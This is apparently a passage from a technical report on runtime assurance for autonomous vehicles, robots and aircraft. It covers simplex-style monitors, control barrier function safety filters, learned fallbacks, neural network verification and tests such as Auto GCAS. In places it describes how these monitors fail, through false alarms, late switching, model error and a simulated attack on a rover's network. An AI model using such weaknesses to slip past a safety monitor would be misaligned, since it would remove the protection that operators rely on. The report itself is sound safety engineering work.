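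A simulating monitor also reduces what engineers have to prove about the fallback. The system can store the last simulated trajectory that passed the check and follow it whenever the fallback fails to produce a new one. Hobbs and colleagues note that the program proposing these trajectories can then be a black box. The monitor, the simulation model and the software that makes the vehicle follow the stored trajectory still have to be correct.

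### Returning control

Once the fallback has taken over, the system needs a rule for giving control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, while a *latched* system waits for a separate release condition. It may wait until the fallback has run for a fixed time or reached a particular state, or until a person has assessed the problem. The system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground is temporarily latched, since it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

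Unlatched systems can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a car's primary controller keeps commanding acceleration near the edge of the safe set. The monitor may reject the command, brake for a tenth of a second until the car is just inside the set again, and return control to the same controller, which commands acceleration again. This can wear out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. A common remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for starting and stopping the fallback. The fallback might start when the margin falls to 1 metre and stop only when it rises above 5 metres.

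Latching prevents rapid switching back and forth but can turn a brief problem into a long interruption. A car that stops for a plastic bag and then waits for a person to release it may block the road for several minutes. The release condition should be stricter after a fault that is likely to recur than after a momentary misjudgement, when the primary controller is probably still usable.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

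Some monitors change the primary controller's unsafe command to the closest permitted one instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. The broader term for a component that modifies or replaces unsafe commands is a safety filter.

The filter needs a rule that tightens gradually as the system approaches the edge of the safe set, and a control barrier function provides one. The function, *h*, measures the system's margin from that edge. The filter allows only commands under which *h* falls no faster than *γh*, a fixed multiple of its current value. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

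For the braking car, let *u* be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The margin then changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*), and the rule becomes

*u* ≤ −*a*(1 − *γh*/*v*)

With *v* = 20 metres per second, *a* = 6 metres per second squared and *γ* = 1 per second, the car may no longer accelerate when the margin is 20 metres, which is 53 metres from the obstacle. With a margin of 10 metres, it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or harder, and with no margin, at the full 6. The switching monitor in the earlier example did nothing until the car was 34 metres from the obstacle, then braked fully.

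The adjusting filter is smoother but acts earlier. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds on the same simple vehicle, the adjusting filters were slightly more cautious. A larger *γ* postpones the intervention and makes it more abrupt. The filter also must solve an optimisation problem at every update, so designers still need a fallback for when it can't find a solution.

### Why filters intervene too often

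A filter that checks whether the fallback would work may block a safe action by the primary controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "safety evaluation on backup" and compares three filters that simulate a fallback but use the result differently.

Backup CBF (control barrier function) simulates the fallback from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. It then adjusts the primary controller's command to stop that margin from shrinking too fast. Model predictive shielding simulates one update interval under the primary controller, followed by the fallback. If the simulation ends safely, the primary controller keeps control for that interval. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Gatekeeper runs the same kind of simulation for many switching times, some several seconds ahead, and chooses the latest switching time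 for which the simulation ends safely.

In one simulated test, a car was driving along a clear motorway lane and could safely continue straight. Its fallback was to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle was in the lane between. Backup CBF and model predictive shielding still made the lane change, because they tested the primary controller's plan by whether the fallback would remain available. Gatekeeper looked further ahead and let the car continue.

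The other test took place in a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a recess in the wall. With Backup CBF or model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the recess and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and then completed the trip.

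| Filter | When it lets the primary controller act freely | Primary kept, corridor | Primary kept, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | The command keeps enough margin along the simulated fallback | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | The fallback works after one more update interval | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | The fallback works at some time within the search horizon | 87.5% | 100% |

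The percentages are averages over only five trials per scenario. Regardless of the trial results, though, gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more, because the switching times it tests include the single one that model predictive shielding tests. Gatekeeper needs more computing, but running the simulations in parallel cut its average computing time in the corridor from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as for model predictive shielding.

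Gatekeeper's extra freedom has drawbacks. Model predictive shielding approves a tenth of a second or less at a time, so the system is never long without a checked fallback. Gatekeeper can approve a plan in which switching would be unsafe for the next four seconds, as long as it is safe in the fifth. If a sensor fails during those four seconds, there may be no safe fallback. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the primary controller and the surrounding traffic will do for up to ten seconds, which is difficult when the controller is learned. I expect gatekeeper to suit a primary controller whose plans are predictable, and the more cautious filters to suit one that might fail suddenly.

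*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes a method that does not depend on predicting the primary controller. It certifies that a switch to the recovery mode remains possible, so engineers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode.

All three filters are also limited by the quality of their one fallback. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated a hospital robot in corridors where stretchers took up the full usable width. The stretchers moved at 3 metres per second and the robot at no more than 2.85. It could neither stop safely nor outrun them, so it had to enter a side room. The researchers' filter simulated a library of fallbacks, including routes into nearby rooms generated on the spot, and the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases. The best filter with a single fallback, gatekeeper, succeeded in 14, but its fallback was to retrace the robot's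 route, which could not work against a faster stretcher.

A version that chose the fallback from its library requiring the smallest change to the primary controller's command succeeded in only one case out of 100. The successful version chose the fallback that left the widest range of commands available. Interfering as little as possible at each moment can thus leave a robot with no good options a few seconds later. Even the successful version checked only 7.2 seconds ahead, with no guarantee beyond that, and 12 of its runs ended in a collision or with no permitted command.

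### False alarms, missed detections and sensor errors

A monitor can switch when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to switch when there is (a missed detection). Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on the system. A lift door that reopens unnecessarily delays its passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing someone. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway, however, can itself cause a crash.

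When a monitor checks frequently, even a small error rate can cause many false alarms. A car's monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the car will have 3.6 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require an error rate of one in 36 million checks. Because real danger is rare, even occasional false alarms can outnumber the necessary interventions. If a car needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours and has one false alarm every ten hours, about 99% of its interventions will be unnecessary. People often switch off such a system if they can, and then they lose its protection.

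There is only weak evidence that looking further ahead reduces both late switches and unnecessary ones. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps a monitor looked ahead. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead. On simulated drives with no faults, it wrongly rejected the primary controller's plan 1% of the time at one step, 8% at four and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The study recommends four steps as the best compromise. The reported success rates are all consistent with about six runs per setting, so the pattern may be partly chance.

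Sensor errors require a further margin. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by 2 metres and its speed reading by 0.5 metres per second. In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20.5 metres per second and is 2 metres closer than it appears, so on the dry road the fallback has to act at a measured distance of about 43 metres instead of 39. Old data can cause a larger error than noise. At 20 metres per second, a half-second-old distance reading is wrong by 10 metres.

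Engineers often add a separate monitor for the sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for regular "heartbeat" signals from each component and for readings outside a reasonable range. If a sensor fails these checks, the system must not base a manoeuvre on its readings. An aircraft with a pilot can disable the automatic manoeuvre, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, so it needs a fallback that can work without the failed sensor.

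Kim, Okamoto and colleagues assume that the robot's map of free space already allows for sensing errors, and leave building such a map to others. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover obstacles that the sensors miss completely.

### Recovery deadlines

Sometimes a monitor should wait after a fault, because the primary controller may be able to recover. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, simulated a spacecraft with a learned controller that can identify and compensate for faulty actuators. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults in which an actuator worked in reverse. But a latched fallback could suppress it, presumably by taking over before it had time to adapt. Shojaei therefore added a recovery deadline, which kept the controller "94.5% autonomous" while the monitor still caught failed recoveries.

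The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past results into a limit for new ones. In its simplest form, engineers record how long the controller took to recover in each test run and sort the times. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, they take the 95th shortest time. If that is 12 seconds, the next recovery has at least a 95% chance of taking 12 seconds or less. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only that the new run is exchangeable with the test runs, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability.

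This guarantee limits false alarms to at most about 5% of the recoveries that would have succeeded, but it does not make waiting safe. If the spacecraft could drift out of the fallback's safe set in eight seconds, a 12-second deadline would be too late, however well it matched the test data. The monitor therefore has to switch at the edge of the safe set, even if the deadline has not passed.

The fallback also needs time to correct a dangerous course. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing designs for guaranteeing that this correction will happen eventually, but not by a particular time. It proposes fallbacks with a guaranteed recovery time and the largest possible safe set.

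A coverage guarantee of 95% is an average over all faults, so coverage of severe faults can be much lower. If 90% of faults are mild and the controller recovers from 99% of those before the deadline, the overall figure would be 95% even if it recovered in time from only 59% of the severe ones. An engineer who cares mainly about severe faults would need to calibrate a separate deadline for them, which requires enough examples of such faults.

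The guarantee fails if new conditions differ from the test conditions. In Shojaei's simulations, even a retrained controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside the range used in training. The guarantee can also fail within a single run, because each moment depends on the one before. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for such data. Its controller updated its limits as new data came in, but coverage was too low at the start of the experiments, before it converged. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines this kind of adaptive method with a learned filter. Such methods correct themselves after errors, which is of little use if the first error is a crash.

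Coverage also measures only how often a limit fails, not how badly. A car that stops 10 centimetres past its predicted position and one that stops 10 metres past it each count as one failure. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tries to correct this with a method that responds more strongly to errors that take the system outside its allowed set than to harmless ones.

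A 95% chance of meeting the deadline is far below the reliability that engineers expect of life-critical systems. The simple method needs at least 19 test runs to give a finite deadline at that level. To reduce the chance of exceeding the deadline to one in a billion, it would need about a billion runs.

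## Can a learned fallback be trusted?

A monitor needs a working fallback to switch to, and for some machines nobody knows how to write one. If a robot hand is holding a wineglass by its fingertips, cutting the power drops the glass, and freezing the fingers may let it slip. The hand has to coordinate sixteen joints to keep its grip as the weight shifts.

### The case for learning

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a network to control a dexterous robotic hand as it moved a wineglass, a knife, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into requested positions. Manually designed safety filters for this kind of task rely on simplified models, and computing a safe set on a grid is infeasible with so many variables. They therefore trained a second network to correct the first network's commands. They rewarded it with up to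 one point for each step that the object stayed in the hand, and less when its correction was large.

In 1,200 attempts on the real hand, with external cameras tracking the object, the corrections cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46, and 40 of those 46 were of the wineglass.

These results support learned corrections more than learned fallbacks. In simulation, the team also tried a learned fallback that took full control whenever a learned estimate predicted a drop. With this fallback, the hand dropped the duck on 8.2% of goals, compared with 9.1% without protection and 4.5% with the correcting network. It also reached far fewer goals.

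Hand-made fallbacks can also be needlessly cautious. If linear equations describe a system and its limits, engineers can derive a fallback and its switching rule by a standard calculation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Engineers often use a simplified model instead, for example by treating a walking robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, and then add a safety margin for what the model leaves out.

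### How close learned filters come

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A critic network estimates the worst harm that would follow a command even if the robot then acted as safely as possible. A backup network learns which command has the lowest estimate, and helps to train the critic. The filter network learns the smallest change to the primary controller's command that makes the critic's estimate acceptable. If no command is acceptable, the same training pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. The primary controller also trains with the filter in place, so it learns to work within the filter's limits.

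The first test of FAITH was a problem with a known solution. A point moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, but is rewarded for moving outwards. The best strategy is to approach the edge and brake just in time. FAITH scored −220.64, within 0.6% of the analytical optimum of −219.37. It kept the point within bounds from every start where that was possible, and did no more harm than the optimal controller from the others.

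There were about 3,700 avoidable starts. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free driving, succeeding in all of them shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,250. The result also depended on the training settings. When the researchers cut the maximum weight on safety to a quarter, the safety rate fell from 100% to 0.01%.

On the simulated humanoid, they compared FAITH with a hand-made filter at several settings. The robot had to stay out of areas that represented people, either while walking normally or after a push:

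| Filter | Stayed clear, walking | Task score, walking | Stayed clear, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Hand-made, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| Hand-made, less cautious setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

In the walking test, FAITH's 99.95% means two failures in 4,096 runs. The less cautious hand-made filter achieved almost the same task score with 12 failures. When the humanoid was pushed, FAITH failed in nearly 600 runs. Its lead of about one percentage point over the best hand-made setting could be due to chance. Some pushes may have been too hard for any controller, but nobody knows how many because the humanoid's true safe set can't be computed.

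FAITH learned to do something the hand-made filter could not. After a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, although its reward did not specifically encourage this. But Zhang and colleagues state that the controller has no formal safety guarantee, and their demonstrations on a real robot produced no failure statistics.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a fallback and filter for four-legged robots that compete to cross each other's line. During training, a simulated adversary tried to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. The trained robot avoided all three in 90.0% of simulated games. Against a human opponent, it avoided them in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The researchers prove that filtering need not make a player easier to exploit, but the proof assumes a perfect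 filter and opponents who also play safely. Opponents who try to exploit a robot are a harder test than most traffic, but a failure rate of one in ten is far too high for a last resort.

### Proving a network safe before use

Researchers can sometimes prove that a finished network is safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, did this for a network that scores every combination of state and command, with zero or below meaning "safe". They proved two conditions for every combination that the network scores as safe:

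1. The current state breaks no safety rule.
2. After the command, at least one further command also scores as safe.

The second condition provides forward invariance. To meet both conditions, the researchers trained the network, searched for counterexamples and retrained it on them. A solver then either found another counterexample or proved that none existed.

A network can satisfy both conditions by scoring nothing as safe. The ordinary network that the researchers used for comparison did this, leaving its verified safe set empty on all four test problems. Their own design, which processes the state and the command in separate branches and multiplies the results, kept a usable safe set on all four. However, the problems were small. They involved a point on a line, a point on a plane, a simple wheeled vehicle and a robot arm, with three to six inputs, and the network had only 2,560 adjustable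 parameters.

General-purpose verifiers can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove narrower properties. The most widely studied is local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For example, a proof might show that a classifier still recognises the stop sign in one photograph when any of the pixels change by up to 1%. The proof would not cover a different photograph of the same sign. For networks that control something, engineers can state properties in physical terms, such as that a collision-avoidance network always advises a right turn when another aircraft is close on the left.

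A verifier calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how these limits can be too loose. For example, a network might take two inputs between −1 and 1, calculate their sum and their difference, and add the two results. The output is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the sum and the difference can each reach 2, so a verifier that tracks only the range of each intermediate value calculates an upper limit of 4. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does.

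More precise verifiers track how each value depends on the original inputs. If the limits are still too loose, they split the range of inputs or treat a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). They continue until they have proved every part or found a counterexample. In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated limits for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and calculating limits is easier than proving a useful property. They also completed a proof for a much deeper image classifier.

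Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in the annual competition that year. The 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 test problems include VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though its inclusion does not mean that the tools could solve every case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also warn that many verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, while computers round their results. Rounding can change whether an output very close to a limit satisfies the property.

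Proving that a learned fallback is safe is harder than proving properties of a classifier, because the proof has to cover the network and the vehicle together, over unlimited time, and from every state in the safe set. This partly explains why researchers can prove properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, while the learned safety filters they have verified have only a few thousand.

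### Checking a certificate during operation

A monitor can reduce the work by checking a network only in the states that the system might soon reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, apply this to a neural certificate, which is a learned function meant to prove that a controller is safe. Their certificate is a control barrier function in the form of a neural network. At each update, the monitor does the following:

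1. It calculates a region containing every state that the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor takes no action.
3. Otherwise, it checks the part of the certificate's boundary that lies in the region. The check is quick because the network reduces to a simple linear formula wherever the same neurons are active.
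4. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor triggers the fallback.

The saving can be enormous. On a six-variable grid with a trillion points, checking a single path might take only about 100 of them.

In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, checking a certificate in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons. For eight layers of sixteen neurons, the check had not finished after two hours. The runtime monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. It also showed that the larger certificate was faulty, finding violations in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

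Because each check takes time, the monitor has to look ahead for as long as the fallback takes, plus two control intervals. A car that needs 3.3 seconds to stop and updates ten times a second would have to look 3.5 seconds ahead. The guarantee also requires every check to finish on time, so measuring the average check time is not enough. The method only determines when to stop trusting the certificate, so the system still needs a reliable fallback.

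### Checking every plan before acting

Black-Box Simplex uses the simulating monitor and stored trajectory described earlier to remove the need for a verified fallback. Any program, including a neural network, can then propose the emergency plan. The system starts with one plan that engineers already know to be safe. At each update:

1. The primary controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever, such as keeping the brakes on.
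3. The monitor simulates the plan and checks that every state is allowed and that repeating the last command will remain safe.
4. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

The earlier car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 36 metres from an obstacle. The fallback outputs a plan to hold that speed for a tenth of a second and then brake. The car would stop within 35.3 metres, so the monitor stores the plan, and the car carries out the first command. At 34 metres, a new plan of the same kind fails the check because it would also take 35.3 metres. The car then follows the rest of the stored plan, braking immediately, and stops in time.

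The result would be the same if the fallback had proposed to accelerate, or had crashed and proposed nothing. The stored plan is safe at the start, the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and carrying out one command leaves the rest of the plan safe. A bad fallback can make the system stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the system unsafe as long as the monitor and its model are correct.

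Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighters that started around a circle and flew towards each other. Their fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen, the networks alone were again unsafe, but Black-Box Simplex maintained a separation of 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500. Black-Box Simplex could also be less cautious than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks were safe but kept the aircraft more than 5,300 feet apart, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

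The method relies heavily on its model. In the F-16 simulation, which had no wind or sensor error, the separation was only six inches above the requirement. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it can't correct for disturbances, and the possible error grows as the plan runs. The monitor can allow for this by checking every state the disturbances might lead to. The researchers did this for seven simulated robots in about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations of motion were linear, which made the calculation much easier.

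Computing time could also limit the method. The researchers' laptop simulated one F-16 at about 55 times real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft took nearly two minutes to cross the circle. A practical version would need faster software or many processors.

### Retraining the primary controller

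In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback is a conventional verified controller that stays fixed, while the primary controller, a neural network, learns from its mistakes. When the fallback takes over, the network continues to propose commands, but the system only simulates each one for one step. The network receives a large penalty if the command would have forced a switch to the fallback. Control returns to the retrained network when the system is far enough from danger, or when a simulation shows that another switch is unlikely soon.

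Retraining the primary controller does not affect the fallback's guarantee, because the proof covers only the fallback, the monitor and the model of the vehicle. Even if retraining made the primary controller worse, the monitor would still check every command. Retraining the fallback would invalidate the proof in an ordinary Simplex system, but not in Black-Box Simplex, where the proof makes no assumptions about either controller.

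Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. On the same 1,000 starting positions, the retrained network would have triggered the fallback in 8 runs, compared with 100 for the original, and it reached the target in 970 runs, compared with 865. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement might be smaller if they were moved.

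The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas, whose fallback switches off the insulin pump. They had deliberately undertrained its network, which gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it gave none.

Researchers disagree about what the network should learn from. Phan and colleagues avoid using the fallback's commands as examples, because the network might learn to imitate its caution. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) argues for using them, because the system then doesn't have to simulate the network's rejected commands. The choice affects performance rather than safety. But retraining changes how the system behaves in normal operation, so earlier tests of the primary controller no longer fully apply.

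### Does the fallback have to be rule-based?

A fallback does not have to be rule-based if a small trusted base can check what it does. In Black-Box Simplex, the clearest example, the fallback can be wrong without making the system unsafe. Its trusted base consists of the monitor, the monitor's model of the vehicle and surroundings, the stored plan, and the hardware and software that carry out the commands. The idea is the same as in Sha's sorting example, where a simple check made an unreliable sorting program safe to use.

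The system still relies heavily on rules, however. The monitor is a rule-based program, and each plan has to end in a maneuver simple enough to remain safe indefinitely. In the F-16 tests, the plans ended with the aircraft flying in circles or flying straight on diverging courses.

The machines that most need a learned fallback are also among the hardest to check. A monitor for the robot hand would need an accurate model of how a wineglass slips between fingertips, and engineers who had such a model might be able to write a conventional fallback instead. At present, engineers have to rely on test results to judge a learned filter for such a hand, which is acceptable if the hand is holding something harmless like a rubber duck, but much less so if it is holding a flask of acid.

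Checking also requires information that may be missing in an emergency. When spray blocks the sensors of the car on the motorway, the monitor can't check new plans against the road ahead. The car can follow its stored plan, but that plan was checked only against traffic detected or predicted before the sensors failed. If another car moves into its path, the guarantee no longer applies. A simple rule that uses a separate sensor, such as a radar, could still respond.

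The case for a learned fallback is strongest when no safe option remains, for instance when a child runs into the road within the car's stopping distance. No controller can guarantee safety then, so using an unverified one gives up no guarantee. If tests show that a learned controller causes less harm than full braking in such cases, engineers have good reason to use it, provided the monitor lets it act only when no plan passes the check and the stored plan is no longer safe.

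## How well have rule-based fallbacks worked in practice?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a rule-based fallback that backs up human pilots rather than an AI system, has saved about a dozen lives. It has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014 and is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

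### Pulling up an F-16

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position, motion and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't need to act, but can override it. The system waits until the last moment to take control because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon override a system that kept interrupting them.

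To wait that long, the system has to estimate how much height a recovery takes. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 metres per second, 45 degrees below the horizontal. It loses about 180 metres in the one second it takes to roll level. It then pulls up at about 5g, but gravity cancels roughly 1g of that, so it curves upwards at about 4g along a circle with a radius of *v*²/4*g*, or 1,600 metres. It loses another 470 metres before it is level, so the recovery has to start at least 650 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the recovery has to start at about 1,000 metres.

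In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover, with no effect. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the speed it had been falling.

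In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot survived a similar blackout without the system, in a jet that fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the pilot woke up after repeated radio calls from another pilot. A person on the radio can therefore sometimes prevent a crash too, but only if the pilot wakes up in time.

The most recent count comes from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes him in December 2026 as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That figure may be old, because Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the same numbers and describes an installation due in 2020 as still in the future. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives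 a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free driving, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one pull-up in 560 would fail. That limit is far above one in a billion, but it is very good for a system that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash. The US Navy evidently agrees. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

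Auto GCAS's monitor doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same system could in principle protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. But its task is unusually easy because mountains don't move, engineers can map them in advance, and climbing is almost always safer than hitting the ground. A car has to avoid other road users who are moving, and no single manoeuvre is nearly always safe for it.

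Pilots and learned controllers also fail differently. The student in Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and could keep flying, but a neural network that dived because it misread its instruments might dive again as soon as it regained control. A list of rescues also doesn't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash.

Auto GCAS is a simple fallback, but it also depends on a lot of other equipment in the aircraft. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor quoted by NOWnews, points out that it can't work if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed. Adapting the system to Taiwan's older F-16s, which had analogue flight controls, has taken years.

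### Tests with learned controllers

Experiments with learned primary controllers are much smaller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the architecture on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. In both, the neural network and the safety software ran on the same chip, but a program called a hypervisor kept them in separate compartments. This separation was meant to prevent a crash or a break-in on the network's side from affecting the monitor or the fallback.

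The pendulum was a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm, which had to keep moving to hold the pole upright. The primary controller was a network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback was a standard formula that set the motor voltage in proportion to the errors in the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The monitor used the same four quantities to calculate an instability index, which was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell to 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback restored its balance.

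The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's answer was late. The full loop, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the control period was 4 milliseconds. A slightly larger network might therefore have sometimes missed its deadline, even if every answer was correct.

The researchers say a guarantee requires predicting the pendulum's next state, but their monitor checked only the current one, which can make it switch too late. They considered this acceptable because their estimate of the safe set was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests. This is reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it means the experiment tested the design without proving it safe.

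The rover had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two bends. Its fallback used only a lidar, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone to 1. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. The team tried three kinds of trouble:

- They drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time.
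- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and it ordered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved towards the walls, but the fallback slowed it down and it finished the course.

The rover got through the last test, but the result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had deliberately made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused constant false alarms in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The side zones therefore depended on the network working correctly, even though the design was supposed to treat it as untrustworthy.

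Nesti and colleagues show sample runs but give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the rover would fail. They openly acknowledge the complexity of the rover's safety side, which needed two processor cores, a version of Linux and a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The braking rule itself is short, but by Sha's argument the core also includes the software beneath it.

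*Context-dependent Runtime Construction*, the October 2026 study mentioned earlier for its stored safe sets, tested two fallbacks on a robot meant for delivering parcels, which had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Both fallbacks followed the path by the same kind of rule. The slower one drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from more positions, while the faster one drove at up to 1.5 metres per second and usually recovered sooner. The researchers caused faults by reversing the primary controller's steering, so that it turned left when it should have turned right.

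In 4,000 idealised simulations, the robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres. The monitor had to predict only one control step (a twentieth of a second) ahead. With both fallbacks available, the monitor could let the primary controller drift slightly further before taking over, an average of 44 centimetres compared with 41 and 39 for the two fallbacks individually.

The real robot had wheels that slipped and motors that took time to respond, and the same one-step monitor let it stray by as much as 11 metres:

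| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation on the real robot | Stayed within 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | No, in any setup |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | No, in any setup |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | Only with a single fallback |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | Yes, in every setup |

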